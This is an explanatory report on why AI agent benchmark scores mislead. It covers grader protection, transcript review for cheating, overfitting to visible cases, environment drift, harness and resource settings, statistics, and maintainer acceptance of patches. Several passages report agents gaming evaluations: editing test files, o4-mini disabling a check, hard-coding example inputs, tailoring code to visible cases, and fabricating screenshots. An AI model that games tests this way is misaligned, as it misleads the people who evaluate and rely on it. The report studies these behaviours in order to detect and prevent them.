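One of the easiest defences is to run a do-nothing agent before testing a real one. Any task it passes needs an explanation. An agent that answers or acts at random can also reveal tasks whose answers are easy to guess, such as a single digit. Both checks take little effort, yet nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had no published result for a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, which had a published result for a search engine.

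Baselines such as a do-nothing agent can reveal only the faults that take no effort to exploit. Such an agent would have scored zero on SWE-Lancer, and its score would not have revealed that the tests were exposed.

### Protecting the grader and reading trajectories

Testers can keep the grader and its tests outside the agent's environment, or restore the original tests before grading, as SWE-bench Verified does. CAISI saw several models edit the test files, and none passed that way. But this defence would not have stopped o4-mini from switching off the check, because the check was in the program the model was supposed to change.

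Finding runs that pass without doing the task requires reading the trajectories. In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI had several language models read each one. Each model received a list of known kinds of cheating with examples, the run's score and the intended solution, then rated its confidence that the agent had cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average was at least 5, and people then confirmed the successful cases. Supplying the intended solution made the models much less likely to report a legitimate method as cheating.

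Judging an agent's trajectory as well as its final result can lower its pass rate substantially. In *WeaveBench*, a judge that looked only at the final result passed GPT-5.5 on 53.5% of the tasks, while one that also read the trajectory passed it on 33.3%. The second judge gave zero to any run with strong evidence of a shortcut, such as a fabricated screenshot. It also marked down poor tool use and other weaknesses, so not all of the 20-point drop came from shortcuts.

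Reviewers also need clear rules to apply. Models that ignore a rule gain an advantage if nobody enforces it, but a rule that is too strict hides what models can do. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench, for example, barred agents from looking up any additional information about the flaw, although CAISI staff thought it reasonable to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions, given in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, allow the source code but forbid detailed analyses of the flaw.

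Even careful review will miss some shortcuts. Kapoor and colleagues note that the records of very long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), and that any single pass through them may miss something important.

### Looking for loopholes before release

If testers find a loophole after publication, they have to regrade old runs or discard them. XLANG audited OSWorld 2.0 for loopholes before releasing it, and other researchers have tried to automate such audits. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents BenchGuard, a system that uses a language model to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment. Experts make the final decision.

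*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that can also read past trajectories, and it found more faults when it did. The system clearly identified 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work, had found and corrected on their own. It could save reviewers a lot of time, but relying on it alone would have left the other seven faults in the benchmark.

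These audits look for mistakes in a task as written. A more direct way to search for loopholes is to tell an agent to attack the grader, as the study of 1,860 terminal tasks did. Benchmark makers can also look for odd patterns in trial runs. For example, if agents pass the hard tasks and fail the easy ones, the hard tasks may contain a shortcut.

### Visible examples and unseen cases

An agent that can see some of the test cases may write code that works only on those cases. Testers can detect this by grading the work on cases the agent hasn't seen. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used this method when asking coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. In each of the ten Creation tasks, the coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases. It can submit its work, see its score on the examples and try again. The final result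 depends on six unseen cases, which are kept outside the coding agent's workspace, as are the scoring rules.

Five models attempted each Creation task once, for a total of 50 runs. Eleven runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but these averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, compared with 11.2 for all 50 runs. A model that did very well on the examples had not usually produced a better agent.

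Most of this gap probably didn't come from shortcuts. The researchers report that one of the eleven builders hard-coded its two examples, writing code for those particular inputs. The unseen cases also test parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so a builder that took no shortcuts but focused too much on the examples would do badly too. Many of the finished agents also barely worked. Across the Creation runs, 58.1% of the recorded attempts at unseen cases failed a basic condition, usually because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

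Choosing the runs with the highest visible scores also makes the gap look larger, since some of those scores were partly luck. In a separate experiment, the researchers had all ten agents rebuilt with a longer time limit per case and did not select the best runs. Scores averaged 70.3 on the visible examples and 31.5 on the unseen cases.

The benchmark's five Optimization tasks give clearer evidence that builders fit their work to the examples. In these tasks, the builder improves an existing agent, and the visible and unseen cases test the same things because they come from the same pool. The agents gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Part of this gap arose because the researchers graded whichever version had scored best on the visible cases, but they also found code or instructions tailored to those cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

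Showing the builder more examples didn't reliably help. On two Creation tasks, builders with two examples scored about 30 points higher on unseen cases than builders with none. With four examples, the average hardly changed on one task and fell from 33.5 to 15.2 on the other. Each average comes from only three runs, so the fall may be due to chance.

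## Unstable environments and run settings

Two runs of the same agent on the same intended task can produce different results because a website has changed, a search engine has blocked the test computer, or a tester has allowed less memory. This is called *environment brittleness*. One common cause is *drift*, a change in a website, package or application after the task was written.

Brittleness is different from the ordinary problems of using a computer, such as slow pages, dropped connections and rearranged shop menus, which a good agent should handle. A single website change can cause both. In one OSWorld task that Epoch AI describes, the agent has to find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults next weekend on TripAdvisor. If TripAdvisor moves its search box, a capable agent will look for it, and an agent that can't find it has a real weakness. But the grader looks for particular elements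 at exact positions in the page's code, so if TripAdvisor reorganises that code, the grader will reject every agent, including one that found the right hotel.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a careful person could still pass the task. If nobody could, an agent's failure is not evidence about its ability.

### Tasks that stop working

When Zhu and colleagues assessed OSWorld in 2025, changes to live websites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. An agent able to do all 46 would therefore score about 72% on them, 28 percentage points too low. A weaker agent's score would fall by less, because it would have failed some of the 13 anyway. Across all 361 tasks in the benchmark, the broken tasks lower a score by at most 3.6 points. More tasks may break later, because about 10% of them rely on live data from the internet.

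AssistantBench, which asks questions about the live web, has the same problem. Dong and colleagues found five broken tasks among its 23 sampled failures. In one, the agent had to find a place to eat. Its DuckDuckGo search returned an error, so it tried Google and got a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block bots.

Agents also meet CAPTCHAs in real work, so whether to count a blocked task as broken is debatable. But a site may show a CAPTCHA to one tester and not to another, depending on how much automated traffic it has seen from each. Counting the task as broken is reasonable when comparing agents, but a company that wants to know whether an agent can search Google from its own offices should count it as a failure.

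Some environments are faulty from the start. OSWorld's battery task was impossible on the simulated computer, regardless of any changes to websites, and anyone who had tried it there would have noticed.

Missing files can also shrink a benchmark. *Web$hell* left out 23 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they need couldn't be downloaded. Its system passed 67.9% of the remaining 789 tasks, or about 536. On the full set it would have scored between 66.0% and 68.8%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it could do. The effect is small, but other studies leave out different tasks. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) couldn't set up WebArena's map site and ran only 660 tasks.

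Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark comes out. If a benchmark depends on an outside service, they advise testers to manage its *rate limits*, which cap how many requests a visitor can send, and to stop the evaluation if the service fails. Otherwise, every task that runs during an outage counts as a failure by the agent.

### Repairs also change the test

Maintainers can fix tasks that drift has broken, but the repaired benchmark is a different test. XLANG's July 2025 update to OSWorld changed most of the instructions and graders, and XLANG had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. When a repair fixes a task that was impossible, scores rise even if agents have not improved, so Epoch AI warns against comparing results from different dates.

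Many publications call every version of the benchmark "OSWorld", so the name doesn't show which version was used. Even the number of tasks can vary, because XLANG's *OSWorld* website accepts results with or without the eight Google Drive tasks.

Repairing faulty tasks can change scores a lot. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. They released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958). Rankings from the old version are probably still reliable, but its scores aren't comparable with scores from the new one.

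The maintainers of Terminal-Bench now use version numbers to show which old results remain usable. A version number has three parts, as in 4.0.0:

- A change in the first part means that testers must run their agents again, because the tasks or the agents' resources have changed.
- A change in the middle part means that they can keep the old runs but must grade them again.
- A change in the last part means that the old results still stand.

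Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. Two of the eight had become too easy, as every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Removing easy tasks lowers the average score and fixing impossible ones raises it, so the change in a model's score between versions 3.0 and 4.0 does not measure progress.

### Live sites, copies and recordings

Live websites are the most realistic setting for a benchmark, but they change without notice and testers can't reset them, so two agents tested a month apart may face different pages. *Web$hell* reduced this problem by running the competing systems at the same time, so that changes in search results would affect them similarly. It also dropped questions from WebWalkerQA, a test of finding information within a website, when the pages with the evidence had disappeared or changed. *Emergence WebVoyager* instead standardises the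 procedure, with rules on how to word each task, handle failures and report results.

A self-hosted copy of a website, such as WebArena's shop, starts in the same state for every agent. But somebody has to build and store each copy, so a benchmark of this kind can include only a few sites. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 gigabytes, according to *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026). The copies also lack the redesigns and outages of the real web unless the designers add them.

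*WARC-Bench* uses web archive files, which preserve real pages so that an agent can interact with them offline. The pages can't change, but a recording contains only what somebody captured, so a search that nobody ran during the recording may return no page. Recordings therefore suit short parts of a job, which are what *WARC-Bench* tests, better than long tasks with many possible routes. The best model completed 64.8% of the benchmark's tasks.

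Copies and recordings of websites are better for comparing agents, because a difference in scores is less likely to come from changes in the websites. Tests on live sites are still useful for checking whether an agent that does well on a copy can also handle the original.

### Adding faults on purpose

A stable copy of a website can also include ordinary problems, as long as every agent faces the same amount. WAREX is a program that sits between an agent and the websites it visits, and can delay a page or replace it with an error message. Kara and colleagues used it on three existing benchmarks, each with its own agent built on GPT-4o. Two of these are REAL, which consists of replicas of popular sites such as Amazon, and WebVoyager, which uses live sites.

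In the network error test, the agent waited 10 seconds and then saw an error page, as if its connection had failed. In the server error test, the page reported a fault at the website. Kara and colleagues expected a good agent to refresh the page, as a person would. They also repeated the tests with an instruction to refresh the page.

| Benchmark | No added fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
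|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% | 30.0% | 41.0% |

After network errors, the WebArena agent usually gave up early and reported tasks as impossible, so its average number of steps fell from 12.6 to 3.2. Server errors had less effect on WebVoyager because its harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails. This doesn't help when the whole connection seems to be down.

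The refresh instruction restored nearly all of WebVoyager's lost score, which means that agent could recover but didn't try to without being told. With the instruction, the agent on REAL took about three times as many steps after a network error but completed slightly fewer tasks.

These results show how badly a fault can affect an agent, not how often faults occur on real websites. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current models, which may recover more easily. In the 2026 version of the paper, Kara and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of recovery from errors, which raised its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%. Developers can therefore probably remove much of this weakness through training.

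### Familiar websites with a different design

Agents should also be able to handle website redesigns. TimeWarp tests this with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs that imitate different periods of the web. The content and the 231 goals stay the same across designs. Old designs may put the search box at the bottom of the page, while modern ones may replace it with an icon or cover the page with an advert. People completed about 97% of the tasks.

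When the small open model Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with numbered labels, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% depending on the page's design. When it read the page's code instead, the range was only 20.4% to 27.8%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that redesigns change the look of a page more than the code underneath.

Training on a single design made a text-reading agent less adaptable. After Qwen-3 4B was trained on the oldest design, its score rose from 22.0% to 23.0% on that design but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on a modern one. Training on five designs raised its score on a sixth, unseen design from 23.0% to 29.7%.

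These experiments used only small models, so the results don't show how today's leading agents would cope. Developers still have a reason to test an agent on more than one design, because training on one set of copied websites might raise its score on those sites but make the agent worse elsewhere.

### The harness and its tools

*Run settings* are the tester's choices about how an agent works, including its harness, tools, step limit, reasoning effort, memory and time. Changing the harness can reverse the order of two models. The official results for WeaveBench, whose tasks need both typed commands and the screen, include two models in four harnesses. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, reprint these pass rates:

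| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 13.2% | 35.1% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |

Each model did best in its own developer's harness and worst in the other developer's. Opus 4.7 looked far better than the other model at these tasks in Claude Code, and far worse in Codex. For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for pairs of a model and a harness.

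Ma and colleagues designed a harness that divides a long job among three roles. A manager keeps a list of the remaining work and chooses the next piece. An executor does that piece without seeing the full history of the job. An auditor then inspects the result and reports to the manager, but can't change anything. The same model can play all three roles.

Qwen 3.7-Plus completed three tasks (2.8%) in the official OSWorld 2.0 test, which allowed one action at a time. In a new harness, it completed nine (8.3%). But the new harness also gave the model a command line, and the model wrote 3.6 times as much text per task.

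The agent that scored 8.3% used both a screen and commands, while agents in the official test took single actions, so some of the gap between this score and another model's official score would come from the tools and the extra computation. Ma and colleagues' result on WeaveBench isolates the harness's effect better, because the same model had commands and a screen in both conditions. Its pass rate rose from 51.8% in Claude Code alone to 80.7% with the manager and auditor added.

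The WeaveBench runs also used 2.3 times as much text, so extra computation could explain part of that gain. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the new harness raised the score from 69.7% to 77.2% while using 24% less text, so dividing the work probably helps in itself.

Step limits are hard to compare across harnesses too. *OSWORLD 2.0* has a default limit of 500 steps, but a model can take far more actions within that limit if the harness lets it send several per step. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of the tasks when it could do this, compared with 13.9% when it sent one action per step.

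*Reasoning effort* is how much a model thinks, usually by writing text to itself, before it acts. More thinking doesn't always help. In TimeWarp, the "thinking" version of Qwen-3 4B beat the standard version by 29.2% to 20.5% when reading the page's code, but the thinking version of the larger Qwen-3 VL 8B scored 12.6%, below the standard version's 24.3%. The thinking and standard versions were trained separately, so these results are only a rough guide to the effect of raising effort on a single model. Long reasoning can also make a model run out of time or exceed its output limit. Both sometimes happened to Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

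Companies' announcements often hide these differences. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the tables that several developers published with their new models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5 at 26.9%, while Meta listed the same model at 50.3%. Their OSWorld 2.0 figures for the model differed by 7.1 points. Google's OSWorld 2.0 figure matched Anthropic's only because Google had copied it.

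### Memory, time and computing power

The computer that runs the test can change the score, even with the same model, harness and tasks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how the company noticed this on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic's scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Container software uses two settings, a guaranteed amount and a limit at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief jump in memory use could end a run. The official leaderboard's system let containers exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

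Anthropic then tested one Claude model with six resource settings, from this strict limit to no limit at all. The effect had two stages:

- When the limit rose to three times the recommendation, errors in the containers fell from 5.8% to 2.1%. The score didn't change by more than chance could explain, because most of the interrupted runs had been heading for failure anyway.
- When Anthropic removed the limit, these errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. The agent was now solving tasks in ways that had been impossible before.

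Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and most generous settings. In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing several large packages for data analysis, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the calculation themselves with Python's built-in tools, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that use little memory, and a generous one favours models that make good use of large tools. Both abilities are worth testing, but a score is hard to interpret if its publisher doesn't state the limit.

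The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Anthropic gives no margin of error for that figure. It also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when many people are using it, but it didn't measure this.

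Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose a lower setting that left the results unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

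### How much of a gap could be chance

Even if two agents have identical settings, one may score higher because the benchmark happens to include more tasks that suit it, or because it was lucky on the day. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically falls from the rate that the agent would achieve over a very large number of similar tasks. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks,

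standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

On OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 20.6% to 13.0%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The standard errors are

√(0.206 × 0.794 ÷ 108) ≈ 3.9 points

√(0.130 × 0.870 ÷ 108) ≈ 3.2 points

If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.9² + 3.2²) ≈ 5.1 points, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −2 to 18 points. Opus 4.8 is probably better on tasks like these, but this calculation does not rule out a tie.

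The results aren't really independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. A *paired comparison* uses this fact by looking only at tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. Suppose that one agent passed 22 tasks and another passed 14, roughly as in the OSWorld 2.0 results, and consider two ways this could have happened:

| | Only the stronger agent passed | Only the weaker agent passed | Chance of a split this uneven if the agents are equal |
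|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger agent passed everything the weaker one did | 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| The agents mostly passed different tasks | 15 | 7 | 13% |

If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss. Eight tosses all land the same way only 0.8% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸), so an 8–0 split is strong evidence of a real difference. A 15–7 split is much weaker evidence, even though it produces the same two scores. Readers can make this comparison only if the developer publishes results for each task as well as the percentages.

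Repeated runs average out the luck of individual attempts, but not the luck of which tasks are in the benchmark. If an agent that scores 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 had a 20.6% chance of passing each task, ten runs would cut its standard error from 3.9 points to 1.2. But if it always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, every run would give the same score and the standard error would remain 3.9. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so repeated runs remove only part of the error, and reducing the rest requires more tasks.

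The new tasks also have to be different enough from the old ones. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, and an agent that can fill in one version of a form can probably fill in the others. With 812 independent tasks, a score of 50% would have a standard error of 1.8 points. If tasks from the same template always passed or failed together, the standard error would be at least 3.2 points, as though there were only 241 tasks. *WebArena Verified* allows for this by averaging the results within each template first, and it reports 95% confidence intervals.

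None of these calculations accounts for a difference in settings. If a tester's containers shut down whenever an agent installs a large package, they will do so in all ten runs.

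## Whether maintainers would merge the passing code

Even if a coding benchmark had accurate tests, no leaked answers and identical settings for every agent, its score would only show how often an agent's patches work. Maintainers want to know more than that before they merge a patch, because they will have to read, extend and repair the code.

### Three standards for a code change

People who say that an agent "solved" a coding task may mean any of three things:

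- The patch *passes the tests* that the grader runs.
- The patch is *correct*. It does what the user asked on every relevant input and breaks nothing else.
- The patch is *acceptable*. The project's maintainers would merge it.

The audits of SWE-bench found that tests can be strict enough to reject correct patches or weak enough to pass wrong ones. Maintainers also merge incorrect code. When Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark from changes to open-source projects, its reviewers often found unusual cases that the projects' own code handled badly. An automated audit also found a security flaw in one project. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the project's original change in 80% of the tasks.

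Correct code can be unacceptable too. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task from the first version of the benchmark that requires the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function called LOG_WARNING. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each long warning will go there. The benchmark treats this as a reason to refuse the patch.

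Maintainers commonly check whether a patch leaves unrelated files alone, follows the project's conventions and is clear enough for the next programmer to change. They usually want new tests too. They will also refuse a patch that breaks another feature, an error that a benchmark's tests may not reveal.

### METR's study of passing patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compared whether code passes the tests with whether maintainers would accept it. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx and one from the testing framework pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests on 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

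The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers rated their reviews highly. It did not tell them whether a person or a model wrote each patch.

METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so many of their objections were probably minor or matters of taste. To allow for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

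normalised acceptance = share accepted ÷ 0.68

A model with 34% of its patches accepted therefore gets 50%. The test scores stay the same, because every human patch passes the tests. METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests.

METR reports the average gap with and without this adjustment. Together, the two gaps imply the approximate averages in this table:

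| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would accept | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Normalised | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

On these figures, the maintainers would have merged about 39% of the agents' passing patches and 68% of the human ones. After adjusting for the human merge rate, they would reject about four in ten of the agents' passing patches, which METR describes as roughly half.

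The human baseline of 68% comes from only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the normalised gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches that were already part of their project. If that made them more lenient, the real baseline is below 68% and the gap is smaller than 24 points.

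All three projects had a gap, which was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the study can't distinguish the strictness of those projects from that of their reviewers.

### Reasons for rejection and the trend

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. They rejected others for breaking other code or not fixing the reported problem. The gap therefore includes both incorrect patches that passed weak tests and correct patches that the maintainers did not want.

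The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had only a few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would have failed the tests with an earlier model now had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

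METR also tested whether the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than normalised acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5 points, so chance could explain the difference. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink. METR considers these results only weak evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly.

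The blog Entropic Thoughts went much further, concluding from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It argued that a flat line predicted the merge rates better than a rising one, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the predictions) of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129. The square roots of these scores give typical errors of about 10 and 11 percentage points. With only five models in the data, that difference is too small to show whether the models had improved.

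The choice of standard also affects a model's estimated *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when tests decided success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Both figures are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate.

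### Whether agents would do better in practice

METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback. In real projects, maintainers often request changes and merge a pull request after the contributor revises it. The human patches in the study were the merged versions, after any such revisions, while the agents' patches were first drafts. METR says that it did not compare people and AI under equal conditions, and that better instructions would probably fix many of the agents' quality problems. Kapoor and colleagues similarly note in their paper on open-world evaluations that audits of this kind don't measure the best an agent can do.

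The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks. Projects normally run tests and formatting tools on every pull request, but METR had placed the patches in old versions of the code where these tools no longer worked. METR did tell the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. In a live project, an agent could have seen a formatting error and corrected it before anyone read the patch.

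Other choices favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches. It also checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient after seeing the same issue several times, and found no sign of either.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the acceptance rates are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. They are stronger evidence that a test score can overstate how much usable code an agent produces without help. METR thinks this overstatement makes its earlier finding that AI tools slowed down experienced developers slightly less surprising.

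### Whether the tests rejected good patches

METR treated every failing patch as unacceptable, which assumes that SWE-bench Verified's tests almost never reject good work. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 issues, and they wanted to merge a failing patch for only one issue (3.7%). OpenAI's audit seems to contradict this, since it found 75 tasks, or 15% of the benchmark, whose tests were too strict or checked for unstated requirements.

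The two teams examined different samples. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently, which are more likely to have unfair tests. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, and did not select them at random. Even in a random sample, finding one issue in 27 would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 18%.

OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task as faulty if its tests would reject reasonable solutions, whether or not an agent had written one. METR counted an error only if an agent had written a patch that failed the tests but that a maintainer would merge. If, for example, a third of the failing patches came from tasks with unfair tests, and maintainers would have merged a quarter of those, METR would expect about two such cases among 27 failing patches, so finding only one would be unsurprising.

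A test can be unfair to the agent and still match the maintainers' decision. In the original SWE-bench's scikit-learn task about the "copy" setting, an agent that made the setting work would fail the tests. The maintainers had decided to retire the setting, which the agent couldn't know, so they would probably have declined its patch too.

METR's main result holds even if the assumption is not exactly right. If maintainers would have merged 18% of all failing patches, the normalised gap would fall from 24 points to about 13. Tests that reject good patches could therefore account for a large part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

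### Pull requests in real projects

Agents now submit pull requests to real projects, where maintainers decide whether to merge them. Most studies of these decisions use AIDev, a dataset of agent-written pull requests on GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from five agents, and the version in *AIDev* (2026) has 932,791. For projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), the 2025 study compared the agents with human contributors. The last two columns below follow from its figures:

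| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open | Merged, as a share of those closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

People did better than every agent on both measures, but the order of the agents depends on how the reader treats open pull requests. Cursor is well behind Codex in the first column and close to it in the last. Claude Code's results come from only 101 pull requests and Cursor's from only 144.

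Later studies used newer versions of the dataset and different filters, and their acceptance rates differ widely. Copilot's rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which counts only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. A company could truthfully quote either figure as "Copilot's acceptance rate", but the two would give readers very different impressions of the agent.

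A rejection doesn't necessarily mean that the code was bad. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, collected 9,799 closed pull requests on which people had commented, and read 353 of the rejected ones:

- 35.7% had clear technical failures, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work.
- 31.2% had a problem with the process. For example, the pull request duplicated another one, or nobody had worked on it for a long time.
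- 33.1% gave no visible reason.

Projects rejected 37% of the 9,799 pull requests. If the sample is typical, about 13% of all the pull requests had a clear technical failure, or up to 25% if every unexplained rejection was the agent's fault. Technical failures accounted for 48% of the rejections of Codex's pull requests and 24% of the rejections of Devin's.

Merged pull requests also need careful interpretation, because reviewers sometimes helped improve them. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests. In 7.7% of these, the agent revised its work after a reviewer's comments, and in another 7.7% a reviewer changed the code directly. These changes usually concerned missing tests, automated checks or the project's conventions rather than the code's main function. This supports METR's view that feedback could fix many quality problems, although a reviewer has to spend time giving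 it.

Other merged pull requests received little scrutiny. In the 2025 study, 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's had no explicit review. Half of the merged Codex pull requests were closed within about 18 minutes. The reviewers may have been confident, or they may not have looked closely.

### Which pull requests reach a project

The gap between people and agents also depends on which changes become pull requests. A developer who uses Claude Code on a laptop can throw away three bad attempts and submit the fourth, so the dataset would contain only the success. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, which then opens a pull request itself. More of Copilot's failures are therefore public. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev does not record whether an agent acted on its own or at a person's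 request, so researchers can't easily correct for this.

The agents also do different kinds of work. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests and 7.8% of people's, and projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes. Mistakes in documentation are less likely to break the software than mistakes in code, so reviewers may be more willing to accept documentation changes.

Whether a pull request is merged also depends on who submits it. *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025) points out that projects reject outsiders' pull requests far more often than those of their own members. A fairer comparison uses the same developers in the same projects. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Watanabe and colleagues did this for Claude Code and found that projects still merged its pull requests less often than those the developers wrote themselves. Even this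 comparison does not isolate code quality, because developers may give agents different tasks from the ones they keep.

METR's study avoids most of these problems because every model attempted the same tasks and METR chose which patches the maintainers saw. Its weakness is that the decisions were hypothetical, so the maintainers didn't have to deal with the consequences of merging a patch.

### Benchmarks that grade to a maintainer's standard

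Several 2026 benchmarks try to include maintainers' requirements in the grading, so that testers don't need a new human review for every model. For the first version of FrontierCode, maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their requirements into *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged, and less serious points such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch receives a weighted score for the requirements it meets.

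Some of these checks are automatic. FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they should fail, and can reject a patch that changes too many lines or touches unrelated files. A language model judges style. Task authors also check whether the grading is too lenient by submitting a deliberately lazy solution, and whether it is too rigid by submitting a valid alternative to the reference solution.

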